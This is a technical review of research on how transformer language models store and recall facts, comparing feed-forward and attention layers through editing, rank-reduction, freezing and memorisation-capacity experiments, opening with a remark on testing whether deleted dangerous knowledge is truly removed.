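Developers might want to delete dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, by changing the weights that seem to store it. The editing results are a reason for caution, because an edit that changes the answer to a test question may have overridden the information and left it in other layers, where another prompt or further training might bring it back. Tests of deletion should therefore include paraphrases, synonyms, reversed questions and questions that depend on the information indirectly. Inspecting the activations of earlier layers would also help, since an overridden fact could still be visible there.

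Most of this evidence also concerns short triples in models from 2022 or earlier. Procedures are a different kind of knowledge, and Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT does not cover them. Removing weights based on curvature doesn't require a list of facts, but it cannot yet target a dangerous subject, and it also weakens recall of harmless facts.

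## Training small models to see where memories form

When a language model trained on web text completes a prompt correctly, researchers often find it hard to tell which parts of the answer were memorised and which came from the prompt. In a small model trained on artificial data, the researcher decides which associations hold throughout the data and which hold only within one sequence. The model can get the first kind only from its weights and the second only from the prompt. The researcher can also save the model at any stage of training, freeze one matrix, or combine parts of two saved versions. But these models usually have only one or two layers and a vocabulary of a few dozen symbols, so their results need checking in real language models.

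### Which weights learn first

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built such a task from the 65 characters in a collection of Shakespeare's text. Most characters follow each other as often as they do in Shakespeare, and the frequencies of these pairs, called bigrams, are the same in every sequence. A few characters, called triggers, are instead always followed by a partner chosen at random for each sequence. If "a" is a trigger and "b" follows it the first time, "b" follows every other "a" in that sequence, but "a" may have a different partner in the next sequence.

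A two-layer transformer solved this task with an induction head. When the triggers were the same in all sequences, it predicted the partner with over 99 per cent accuracy from a trigger's second occurrence onward, compared with about 55 per cent for a one-layer model. With these fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to the characters that had been triggers in training, not to other repeated characters. Its QK match had therefore stored an association learned in training, namely which characters are triggers, and this counts against the strict exclusivity claim.

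To see when each matrix learns its part, the researchers simplified the model so that they trained only three attention matrices and one feed-forward matrix. They worked out which pairs each attention matrix would have to store as an associative memory, then measured how many it returned correctly during training. The feed-forward layer learned the bigrams quickly, while the induction circuit took longer. Within the circuit, the output matrix of the second-layer head learned first, then that head's key matrix, and finally the key matrix of the first-layer head, which attends to the previous character.

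This order makes sense because an untrained head gives every position about the same weight, so its output is an average of the whole sequence. The partner is always somewhere in that sequence, so the output matrix gets a weak signal to raise the scores of characters the head reads. Attending to the right position helps only after the output matrix has learned this. When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, the key matrices learned nothing, but the output matrix could learn its pairs while the key matrices were frozen. Im and colleagues' theory of early training predicts the same order.

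### A noise token in the feed-forward layer

In Bietti's task, each prediction depends either on the bigrams or on the current sequence. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, made the two compete for the same prediction. Each sequence again has a random partner for the trigger, but with probability $\alpha$ a noise token, the same in all sequences, takes the partner's place. Every sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

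They compare this to the prompt "John gave a book to". In English, "the" is a likely next word after "to", whereas "Mary" is likely only if the prompt has mentioned her. The noise token plays the role of "the", and the partner that of "Mary".

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and trained a two-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer in each layer. The model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. They then removed the second feed-forward layer without retraining, and the probability of the correct partner rose to about 0.98. The second layer's attention head attended to the positions where the correct partner followed the trigger, not to those with the noise token. In this model, the noise association therefore came from the second feed-forward layer and the partner from attention.

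This separation is one of the cleanest in the literature, but attention also holds an association from training. To skip the noise token, the head must have learned which token is noise. According to Chen and colleagues, its QK match contains a positive term for positions that follow the trigger and a negative term for the noise token. The head uses this learned association to avoid the noise token instead of predicting it.

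The separation also depends on which layer the researchers remove. Without the first feed-forward layer, the model predicted noise with high probability, so that layer must have helped it predict the partner. In a version where the second feed-forward layer was only a linear map, removing either layer improved the prediction, and removing the first improved it more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feed-forward layers in general hold the associations common to all the data.

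### Why the feed-forward layer learns the noise first

The model learned to predict the noise token nearly every time within about five training steps, and learned to find the partner only later. Chen and colleagues explain this order by comparing the gradients that reach the two parts of the model at the start of training.

At the last position, the feed-forward layer always receives the vector for the trigger, and the next token is noise half the time. Every training sequence therefore gives the layer the same clear signal. The attention head starts by averaging all the tokens in the sequence, and only one of these is the trigger, while the rest vary from sequence to sequence.

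The researchers proved a version of this for a one-layer model with a linear feed-forward layer, attention, and all trainable weights starting at zero. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary tokens and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step, the two parts raise the score of the noise token above all others by approximately

$$\eta\,\alpha \ \text{ (feed-forward)}, \qquad \eta\,\frac{\alpha}{N} \ \text{ (attention)}$$

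With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, these are $0.5\eta$ and about $0.008\eta$. Both also have a random error that shrinks as the step uses more training sequences. The number of sequences needed to make the signal reliable barely depends on $N$ for the feed-forward layer, but grows at least in proportion to $N$ for attention.

A higher learning rate for attention could make up for its weaker signal, but it would also amplify the random error. The theorem and the experiments on this task both use plain gradient descent. Many language models train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, so for them the difference in signal size may matter less than the difference in noise.

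Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, most of what the model still has to learn concerns the partner. A second theorem, which assumes unlimited data, shows that the QK match then starts to favour positions where the partner follows the trigger. The proof relies on the noise token being rarer in the data than other tokens. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would reverse if the noise token were more common, so the theorem explains their experiment better than it explains "the", one of the most common words in English.

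### The same association stored in attention

When the researchers trained the model without feed-forward layers, it still learned both the partner and the noise. Attention must then store the noise association, and they traced it to a small part of the value matrix. They showed this with a linear associative memory that maps each input token to itself most of the time and to the noise token otherwise.

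Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and the memory gives the right output a score of 4, the noise token 3 and the wrong output −7. With one column per input and rows for the outputs A, B and noise, the matrix splits into two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & -7\\ -7 & 4\\ 3 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5.5 & -5.5\\ -5.5 & 5.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1.5 & -1.5\\ -1.5 & -1.5\\ 3 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

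This is the singular value decomposition, with singular values of 11 and about 5.2. The larger part distinguishes A from B, and the smaller part raises the noise token's score for both. After a softmax, the full matrix gives the right output a probability of 73 per cent and the noise token 27 per cent. Removing the smaller part raises the right output's probability to 99.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces this kind of split for two inputs and noise levels between 0.2 and 0.4. The effect was much weaker in the transformer without feed-forward layers. Keeping only 5 per cent of the rank of one value matrix in the first layer made the model slightly better at predicting the partner, but keeping only 1 per cent ruined its performance.

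Attention can therefore store the noise association when it has to, as expected from the constructions by Nichani and colleagues that store facts in attention heads. In the model with both parts, the feed-forward layer probably stored the association because it learned faster, not because attention could not store it.

### Removing generic words from language models

The idea of removing parts of feed-forward layers came from a result on full-sized models. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced a single weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its largest singular values. They call the method LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). It requires no further training, but they have to search for the best layer, matrix and number of singular values, using a fifth of each task's test questions.

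On the CounterFact questions that Meng and colleagues wrote to test ROME, this trimming raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent. The gains came mostly from trimming feed-forward matrices in the later layers. Trimming the early feed-forward layers made the model worse, and trimming attention matrices made little difference. Other models gained much less on the same questions. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, for instance, went from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent.

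When GPT-J got a question right only after the trimming, the original model had often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues instead kept only the small singular values, the model produced either these common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the parts of the matrix with large and small singular values promote conflicting answers, and that the model outputs a common word as a compromise. They leave open why such noise builds up in the later feed-forward layers.

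The improvement was largest for facts that rarely appear in GPT-J's training text. Since LASER only removes information, the model must already have stored these facts, and other contributions must have outweighed them. A model can therefore store more facts than its accuracy on factual questions suggests.

Chen and colleagues connected this to their noise token with a test on Pythia-1B. They gave it the prompt "Madrid is located in" and kept 1.25 per cent of the rank of the first feed-forward matrix in the last layer:

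| Next word | Full model | After LASER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | ÷ 18 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | ÷ 35 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | × 3.8 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | × 1.9 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | × 2.2 |

If the trimming had only lowered the probabilities of "the" and "a", every other word's probability would have risen by the same factor, about 2.2. "Northern" and "southern" rose by roughly that factor, but "Spain" rose by more. The part that LASER removed must therefore also have lowered the probability of "Spain" relative to "northern" and "southern".

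Still, the full model could recall which country Madrid is in. When it continued the sentence, it wrote that Madrid is located in the north of Spain, which is the right country but the wrong region. It also predicted "Spain" when the prompt ended in "in the country of". At least for this prompt, LASER made the model name the country sooner rather than supplying a missing fact. Some of the gain on CounterFact may have the same cause, because many of those questions can also be followed by "the".

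This experiment also doesn't show that feed-forward layers hold generic words while attention holds facts. Chen and colleagues count recalling Spain from "Madrid" as reasoning from context, because the model has to combine the subject with the relation. They reserve "distributional association" for predictions that depend only on the last token. By their definition, recalling a fact stored in a middle feed-forward layer would still count as reasoning from context. LASER changed only the last layer's feed-forward matrix, so earlier feed-forward layers could still have supplied "Spain".

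Trimming a late feed-forward layer improved accuracy on a test of school mathematics problems when the prompt contained few worked examples, but reduced it when the prompt contained many. With one example, Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent. With the usual eight, Phi-3 fell slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent, so these layers evidently hold some useful information as well as unwanted associations.

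### Learning to memorise random sequences

Chen's task has only one association to memorise, but Nguyen and colleagues trained models to memorise 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. The most frequent sequence appears about 850,000 times in the first 40,000 training steps, and the rarest about eight times. The researchers count a sequence as memorised once the model predicts 90 per cent of its bits correctly.

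Rare sequences needed fewer presentations than frequent ones. If $k$ is a sequence's rank, from most to least frequent, the number of presentations $n_k$ fell as

$$n_k \propto k^{-\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ about 0.85 in one-layer models and 0.7 in 12-layer models. A sequence ten times as rare therefore needed only about a seventh or a fifth as many presentations. Models reach the rare sequences later in training, so the researchers concluded that models get better at memorising with practice, which they call meta-memorisation.

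They also worked out how fast this ability grows. Let $r(t)$ be the number of bits a model stores from one presentation at training step $t$, and $R(t)$ the total of $r$ up to that step. A sequence that makes up a share $p_k$ of the data is memorised at the step $\tau_k$ where $p_k R(\tau_k)$ reaches 100 bits. Since $p_k$ is proportional to $1/k$, $R(\tau_k)$ grows in proportion to $k$. The step itself is $\tau_k \propto n_k / p_k \propto k^{1-\gamma}$. Combining the two gives

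$$R(t) \propto t^{\,1/(1-\gamma)}, \qquad r(t) \propto t^{\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

For $\gamma = 0.7$, the exponent of $r$ is about 2.3, so a model stores five times as much per presentation after twice as much training. This estimate is imprecise because the exponent rises quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, reaching 5.7 at $\gamma = 0.85$. The same power law fit models of all sizes, but it held for longer in larger models.

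Replacing all the sequences halfway through training tested this idea. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, then rose much faster than it had at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The new sequences had nothing in common with the old ones, so the models must have carried over a general ability to memorise.

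Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this ability to attention. During training, they repeatedly showed a one-layer model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a linear classifier to identify each sequence from the model's activations. The classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time early in training when it used the attention outputs, and it kept improving. Its accuracy with the feed-forward outputs stayed well below 50 per cent and later fell. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

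The result for attention shows that the heads learned to give the feed-forward layer a distinct cue for each sequence. It can't reflect stored memories, because the model had never seen these sequences. The lower figure for the feed-forward layer is not evidence against storage there, because that layer only has to predict the next bit, and many different sequences have the same next bit.

A related experiment tested whether better cues make memorising easier. Every 50 steps, the researchers copied the model, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Copies whose attention outputs distinguished sequences better memorised more. However, copies from later in training started with feed-forward weights that had been trained for longer, which may account for part of the improvement.

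The component swap is still the strongest evidence on where the memories are stored. Combining the old feed-forward weights with the newer attention weights brought back above-chance recall of sequences the final model had forgotten. Full recall would be surprising even if the old feed-forward weights held all the memories, because the attention weights had trained for another 40,000 steps and may have been sending different cues.

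Nguyen and colleagues don't report the reverse swap, with old attention weights and new feed-forward weights. If that hybrid also recalled old sequences, attention would have to store some of the information too. The published swap therefore supports the claim that feed-forward layers store the information, but not that they alone store it.

The researchers also built a simplified model in which a few heads compress a sequence into a short cue and a dense associative memory stores the sequences. This model also learned faster after a switch, and the speedup was larger with more heads. The researchers trained another version to retrieve the right sequence instead of predicting the next bit. Even when they froze the weights that produce the cues after the switch, accuracy on new sequences was about as high as before. Reusable cues are therefore enough to produce meta-memorisation, but this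 result can't establish that transformers divide the work this way, because the researchers built the division into the model.

### Bigrams before attention, facts after it

In the experiments by Bietti and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the feed-forward layer learned before attention did. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found what looks like the opposite order for facts. They trained language models on synthetic biographies of invented people, so the models could learn facts about those people only from training.

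The models learned in three phases. First they learned the general statistics of the biographies, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Performance then stopped improving, and the models learned which facts belong to which person only after this plateau. The attention circuits needed for recall formed during the plateau. To test whether the lack of these circuits had delayed learning, the researchers took attention patterns from a model that had trained for longer and used them in a new model during its training. The new model learned the facts sooner when the patterns came from a later stage of training.

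The two orders are compatible because a feed-forward layer can only store an association once it receives a suitable cue. It can learn that "the" often follows "in" from the current token alone, which is available from the first training step. Learning where a person was born requires the person's full name and the relation, which are spread across several earlier positions. Until attention brings them together, the layer can learn which birthplaces are common but not who was born where. The same applies to Nguyen's models, which learned nothing when their attention weights were zero.

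Nichani and colleagues found a similar stage in a model without feed-forward layers, which at first gave answers that fitted the relation but ignored the subject. Such a plateau therefore shows only that the model learns to use the relation before it learns to use the subject, not which part of the model stores the facts.

Pythia-1B learned in a similar order on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues tracked its predictions for "Madrid is located in" during training. "The" became likely after about 10 steps, and the probability of "Spain" rose only later. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model also predicted "the" at first and began to prefer the correct name after about 2,000 steps.

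When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on facts about new people, it quickly lost facts about the old ones, while its attention patterns stayed stable. This resembles the switch to new sequences in Nguyen's experiments, and it suggests that the new facts overwrote old ones in the feed-forward layers. But the heads' OV maps could also have changed, so stable attention patterns don't prove that the lost facts were in the feed-forward layers.

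## How much a model can memorise when one kind of layer is frozen or removed

If only feed-forward layers store associations, a model trained without them should memorise almost nothing. Researchers have trained such models and found that how much they memorise depends heavily on how often they see each fact during training.

### Counting bits per parameter

Researchers measure memorisation in bits because the number of facts alone can mislead. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives the example of five facts that all have the same answer. A model can recall all five by giving that answer every time, which takes almost no memory. Storing one of 512 equally likely answers takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits.

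Dong and colleagues gave their models $512^2$, or 262,144, random pairs of keys and values, with 512 possible values. The whole set contains $9 \times 262{,}144 = 2{,}359{,}296$ bits. Their standard transformer has 790,400 trainable parameters and recalled every pair, so it stored

$$\frac{2{,}359{,}296 \times 1.00}{790{,}400} \approx 2.98 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

This figure is a minimum, because the model had nothing left to learn and might have had room for more pairs.

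For models that recall only some of the pairs, Dong and colleagues multiply the total by the accuracy. This measure is rough because it doesn't count partial knowledge, such as when a model has narrowed an answer down to two candidates. A finer measure uses the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right answer. It counts $9 + \log_2 p$ bits as stored about that answer, which is 9 bits if $p = 1$, 8 bits if $p = 1/2$ and none if $p = 1/512$.

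### Biographies without feed-forward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used the finer kind of count. They trained GPT-2-style models on English biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, so that item adds no information. The other five items and a random pronoun contain 47.6 bits per person. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur, which adds about 7.3 bits per person for a million people. A million biographies therefore contain about 55 million bits, not counting grammar and wording.

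Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact in training, in any wording. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. At about 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 27 million parameters to store a million biographies. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

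Allen-Zhu and Li then repeated the experiment with smaller feed-forward layers and with none. With vectors of length $d$, the standard layer has $4d$ neurons and the smaller one has $d$:

| Feed-forward layers | Parameters per transformer layer | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | $12d^2$ | about 2 | about 1 |
| A quarter of the size | $6d^2$ | about 2 | about 1 |
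| None | $4d^2$ | about 2 | lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

These are ratios, so a model still loses about two thirds of its capacity when its feed-forward layers are removed, because they contain two thirds of the parameters in each layer. But an attention-only model with as many parameters as a standard one can store about as many biographies.

The embeddings cannot explain how a model without feed-forward layers memorises these biographies. If such a model otherwise has the shape of the smallest GPT-2, its attention heads have about 28 million parameters and its embedding table has only about 2.5 million. The table would have to hold about 24 bits per parameter to store everything by itself. The claim that only feed-forward layers store facts is therefore false for these models. Nichani and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward parameters can replace each other in one-layer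 models, whereas this evidence comes from models that have many layers and learn from sentences.

### Why the number of exposures matters

After 1,000 exposures, training is largely complete, so the amount memorised mainly reflects the model's capacity. After 100, it also reflects how fast the model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret the drop at 100 exposures as slower learning, because the same design catches up later. They tried three learning rates for the models without feed-forward layers and reported the best result, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the drop.

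Gated feed-forward layers also slowed learning. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much per parameter as the LLaMA design, and replacing LLaMA's gated layers with ordinary ones closed most of the gap. At 1,000 exposures, the two designs were about equal, except in very small models.

Feed-forward layers may speed up learning because they get a clearer signal early in training, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with a noise token. That explanation fits simple word pairs better than biographies, where feed-forward layers also need attention heads to combine the parts of a name.

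Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, but many facts appear far less often in real training text. Models also stored up to 20 times less per parameter about people with 100 exposures each when seven eighths of the training text described other invented people, most of whom appeared only once. Feed-forward layers may therefore matter more for rare facts in a real model than the result at 1,000 exposures suggests.

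### Six facts in one attention head

Wong shows how attention can hold facts with a small example. Astrid and Bernard were born in Singapore and Colin in Malaysia. Astrid and Colin live in Malaysia and Bernard in Singapore. A prompt consists of a name and a relation, and a single head gives both tokens a weight of one half. Its OV map adds these scores for the two countries:

| Token the head reads | Malaysia | Singapore |
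|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born in", the head averages the third and fourth rows and gets 2 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, which is correct. For "Astrid born in", it gets 0 and 1, also correct. The other four facts work the same way.

The head weights both tokens equally whatever they are, so it does no matching. All the content is in the OV map, and in this example each relation has a default answer that some names override. The head answers both questions about Astrid correctly, even though her row in the table is empty. Wong also trained single-layer attention-only models on random databases, and their capacity depended more on the size of the value and output matrices than on that of the query and key matrices.

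### Freezing one part at its random starting values

Dong and colleagues compared four versions of a small two-layer transformer. One was an ordinary model. In two others, they froze either the feed-forward layers or the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. The fourth is their model with fixed random attention, which ignores the text. The table also includes their test of looking up one of up to 30 pairs in the prompt:

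| Model | Random pairs memorised | Bits per trainable parameter | Trainable parameters | Retrieval from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 | 100% |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 | 100% |
| Frozen queries and keys | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 | 97% |
| Fixed random attention | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 | 11% |

(The paper's running text swaps the bits per parameter of the two frozen models. The figures here come from its table, which agrees with the formula.)

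Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced memorisation the most and did not harm retrieval, as the common account predicts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model had only half as many trainable parameters as the standard one. But it memorised only a fifth as many pairs, so the feed-forward layers contributed more to memorisation than their share of the parameters would suggest.

The 19 per cent still doesn't measure how much attention stored. The parameter counts imply vectors of length 128, so attention has about 132,000 trainable parameters and the rest of the model has about 263,000, nearly all in the embedding and output matrices. Unlike in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, the embeddings could hold a large part of what this model memorised. The frozen feed-forward layers also still transformed their input, and a random layer followed by a trained output matrix can serve as a memory.

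The models also trained for only 10,000 steps. Dong and colleagues don't give the batch size for this comparison, but their other memorisation runs used batches of 256 to 1,024 pairs. At those sizes, each pair would have appeared about 10 to 40 times, well below the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers lag behind. Part of the drop to 19 per cent may therefore come from slow learning rather than a lack of capacity. If so, the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

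The model lost 31 per cent of the pairs, or about 730,000 bits, when its query and key matrices were frozen. Those matrices have only about 66,000 parameters, so each parameter would have had to store 11 bits to account for the loss directly. More plausibly, learned matching gives the other weights better cues, and Dong and colleagues also conclude that the two kinds of layer work together. The losses from freezing the feed-forward layers and from freezing the queries and keys add up to 112 per cent, so they can't be the shares that each part stores.

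With larger models and tuned settings, the model with frozen queries and keys memorised all the pairs, and so did the one with fixed random attention. Dong and colleagues don't report a matching result for frozen feed-forward layers.

### Matching with random queries and keys

The model with frozen queries and keys still retrieved the right value 97 per cent of the time. Its query-key matrix $M$ is random and fixed, but the score $x_i M x_j^{\top}$ also depends on the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. Training can change these vectors through the embeddings, the value matrices and the feed-forward layers until the scores are highest at the right positions. Dong and colleagues found an induction circuit in this model.

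They also proved that one layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. The theorem doesn't limit the number of heads, so it doesn't show that such a layer is efficient. In the experiments, the frozen model's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs in the prompt grew.

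Fixed random attention can't adapt in this way because its weights don't depend on the vectors. The difference also appeared on ordinary text. On educational web pages, log perplexity (lower is better) was 3.05 for the standard model, 3.16 with frozen queries and keys, and 4.08 with fixed random attention. Retrieval therefore needs attention weights that depend on the input, consistent with the matching claim, but a model can learn what to match without changing its query and key matrices.

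### Why estimates of capacity differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, none of which a model can predict from a general rule. As the researchers enlarged the data set, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. They took the highest value as the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

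*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and arrived at 0.78, or 0.83 when the fitted line had to pass through zero. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 bit for their random bit sequences. The estimates therefore span a wide range:

| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51 with 16-bit weights, 3.83 with 32-bit weights |
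| Dong and colleagues | Random pairs | at least 2.98 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bit sequences, mostly rare | 0.5 to 1 |

Training time explains some of the spread. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a model saw each sequence in their largest set of 8 million about 256 times. By then, one model had stored only a little over half as many bits from that set as from smaller ones, and the researchers expected the number to keep rising with more training.

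The studies also differ in what they count as memorised. Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also use weights to learn how the sentences are worded. When each person's biography always had the same wording, capacity fell slightly, apparently because the models memorised the wording too. Reciting a sequence also differs from recalling a person's birthday, because in recitation the preceding tokens serve as the cue.

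In two sets of experiments, numerical precision above 8 bits per weight had little effect on capacity. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the bits in each weight from 16 to 32 raised capacity by only 9 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li could round trained weights to 8 bits without a noticeable loss, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

These figures estimate what particular training runs achieved, so a model's true capacity may be higher. The set-ups differ so much that comparing figures across studies reveals little, and the 1.13 bits that Dong and colleagues measured with frozen feed-forward layers can't be compared with the 2 bits of Allen-Zhu and Li's attention-only models. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, but Morris and colleagues measured whole models, so their estimate cannot show how much each kind of layer holds.

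### Storage when both kinds of layer are present

A model without feed-forward layers has to store everything in attention and the embeddings. An ordinary model can also use its feed-forward layers, so its attention heads may store almost no facts even though they could hold many.

The best evidence that attention also stores facts comes from models whose feed-forward layers are a quarter of the usual size. Ignoring the embeddings, a standard layer has $12d^2$ parameters and holds $24d^2$ bits, at 2 bits per parameter. If only feed-forward layers stored facts, their $8d^2$ parameters would need to hold 3 bits each. A layer in the smaller version holds $12d^2$ bits, so its $2d^2$ feed-forward parameters would need to hold 6 bits each. They could in principle be twice as dense, but it would be a strange coincidence if the increase were just enough to keep the overall ratio at 2 bits per parameter.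 It is more likely that attention stores part of the information in both versions.

This argument applies to models that are nearly full. In a model with spare capacity, the part that learns faster may store most of the facts, and the results at 100 exposures suggest that the feed-forward layers learn faster.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests whether a transformer reads its facts from an artificial feed-forward layer by replacing that layer with one that holds different facts. If the model's answers change to match, the facts were not stored in attention. Four changes to the model together were sufficient to make it use the layer. One was to fix attention's value and output matrices at the identity, so that attention could only pass vectors on. In an ordinary model, these matrices can learn facts.

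None of the four models that Dong and colleagues trained isolates the contribution of attention's value and output matrices, because the value matrices remained trainable in all of them. A more direct test would freeze both sets of matrices, train the rest of the model until it can memorise no more, and compare the drop in capacity with the share of the parameters in those matrices. The result would still need careful interpretation, since frozen random matrices might also pass on poorer cues.

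In the largest current models, the sizes of the attention and feed-forward layers may matter more than what each kind could do. Allen-Zhu and Li found that, after 1,000 exposures to each fact, an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture of 32 experts, although the mixture used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, attention has less than 1 per cent of the parameters. If the ratios from these small models carried over, attention could hold only about 1 per cent of what the model can store.

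## When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its prompt or its weights by telling it something false. For example, they tell it that the capital of Poland is London, then ask it for the capital of Poland. The answer "London" would come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from the weights. Researchers can then intervene on one part of the model and see how the answer changes to learn which source that part supports.

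### What decides the winner

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts. They ran the prompts on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and counted how often each name occurs in Pythia's training text.

The more often a country occurred, the more often the models gave its memorised capital. As models got larger, they also did so more often, first for frequent countries and then for rarer ones. Both results fit the finding that models store more about facts they have seen more often. The models were also less likely to repeat a common false capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. This can't be because they stored the true fact more strongly, since the frequency of "Beijing" doesn't affect how well a model has learned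 Poland's capital.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and added five other relations. Larger models again tended to favour the memorised answer. Part of this trend arises simply because small models often have no memorised answer to give. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt.

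The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen reports training these models on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so they may have learned even rare capitals well. Fouilhé and colleagues also estimated frequencies from a general word list, which may not match the frequencies in Qwen's private training data.

The wording of the question could matter far more. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when a plain question followed the false statement, but did so 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country). Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the prompt from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered one Ministral model's by 39 percentage points. Results from a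 single format are therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on its weights in general, and most experiments on individual heads have used only one.

### Reversing one attention head

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each head's output raised the score of the memorised capital relative to the false one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, a head in layer 15, which they called a memory head, consistently favoured the memorised capital, while a head in layer 19 favoured the capital in the prompt.

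They then multiplied the memory head's values by a factor $\alpha$, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 switches it off. A factor of −0.7 worked best for making the model follow the prompt. Answers from the prompt rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. The country's frequency no longer made a difference.

A negative factor makes the head subtract what it normally adds, which has a larger effect than removing the head. Suppose the head favours "Warsaw" over "London" by 3 points and the rest of the model favours "London" by 1, so the model answers "Warsaw" by a margin of 2. Removing the head would make "London" win by 1, while multiplying its output by −0.7 would make "London" win by 3.1. Reversal can therefore change answers that removal would not, so 86.2 per cent overstates how much the intact model depends on this head.

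Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers to only 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough because facts are also connected with the feed-forward layers. The head is also specialised, as the main directions in its OV map represent geographical words. The same intervention failed on the wider range of facts in CounterFact, where memorised answers and answers taken from the prompt both became less frequent.

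### Favouring a fact by suppressing its rival

An attention head can support the memorised answer without containing it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model answered with the false word in 96 per cent of 10,000 cases. The researchers projected each component's output at the final position onto the vocabulary and compared the scores it gave to "Google" and "Apple". The first five of the 12 layers had almost no effect on the difference between the two scores. In the later layers, attention contributed more to it than the feed-forward layers did.

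Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70 per cent of the attention heads' total contribution in favour of the true answer. Both attended mainly to the false word and lowered its score, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, without particularly raising the score of the true one. Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 per cent.

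These heads don't need information about who developed the iPhone. Once they have weakened "Google", the support "Apple" already has from other parts of the model can be enough to make it the answer. So a head's large effect on factual answers isn't evidence that it stores facts, or even that it passes them on.

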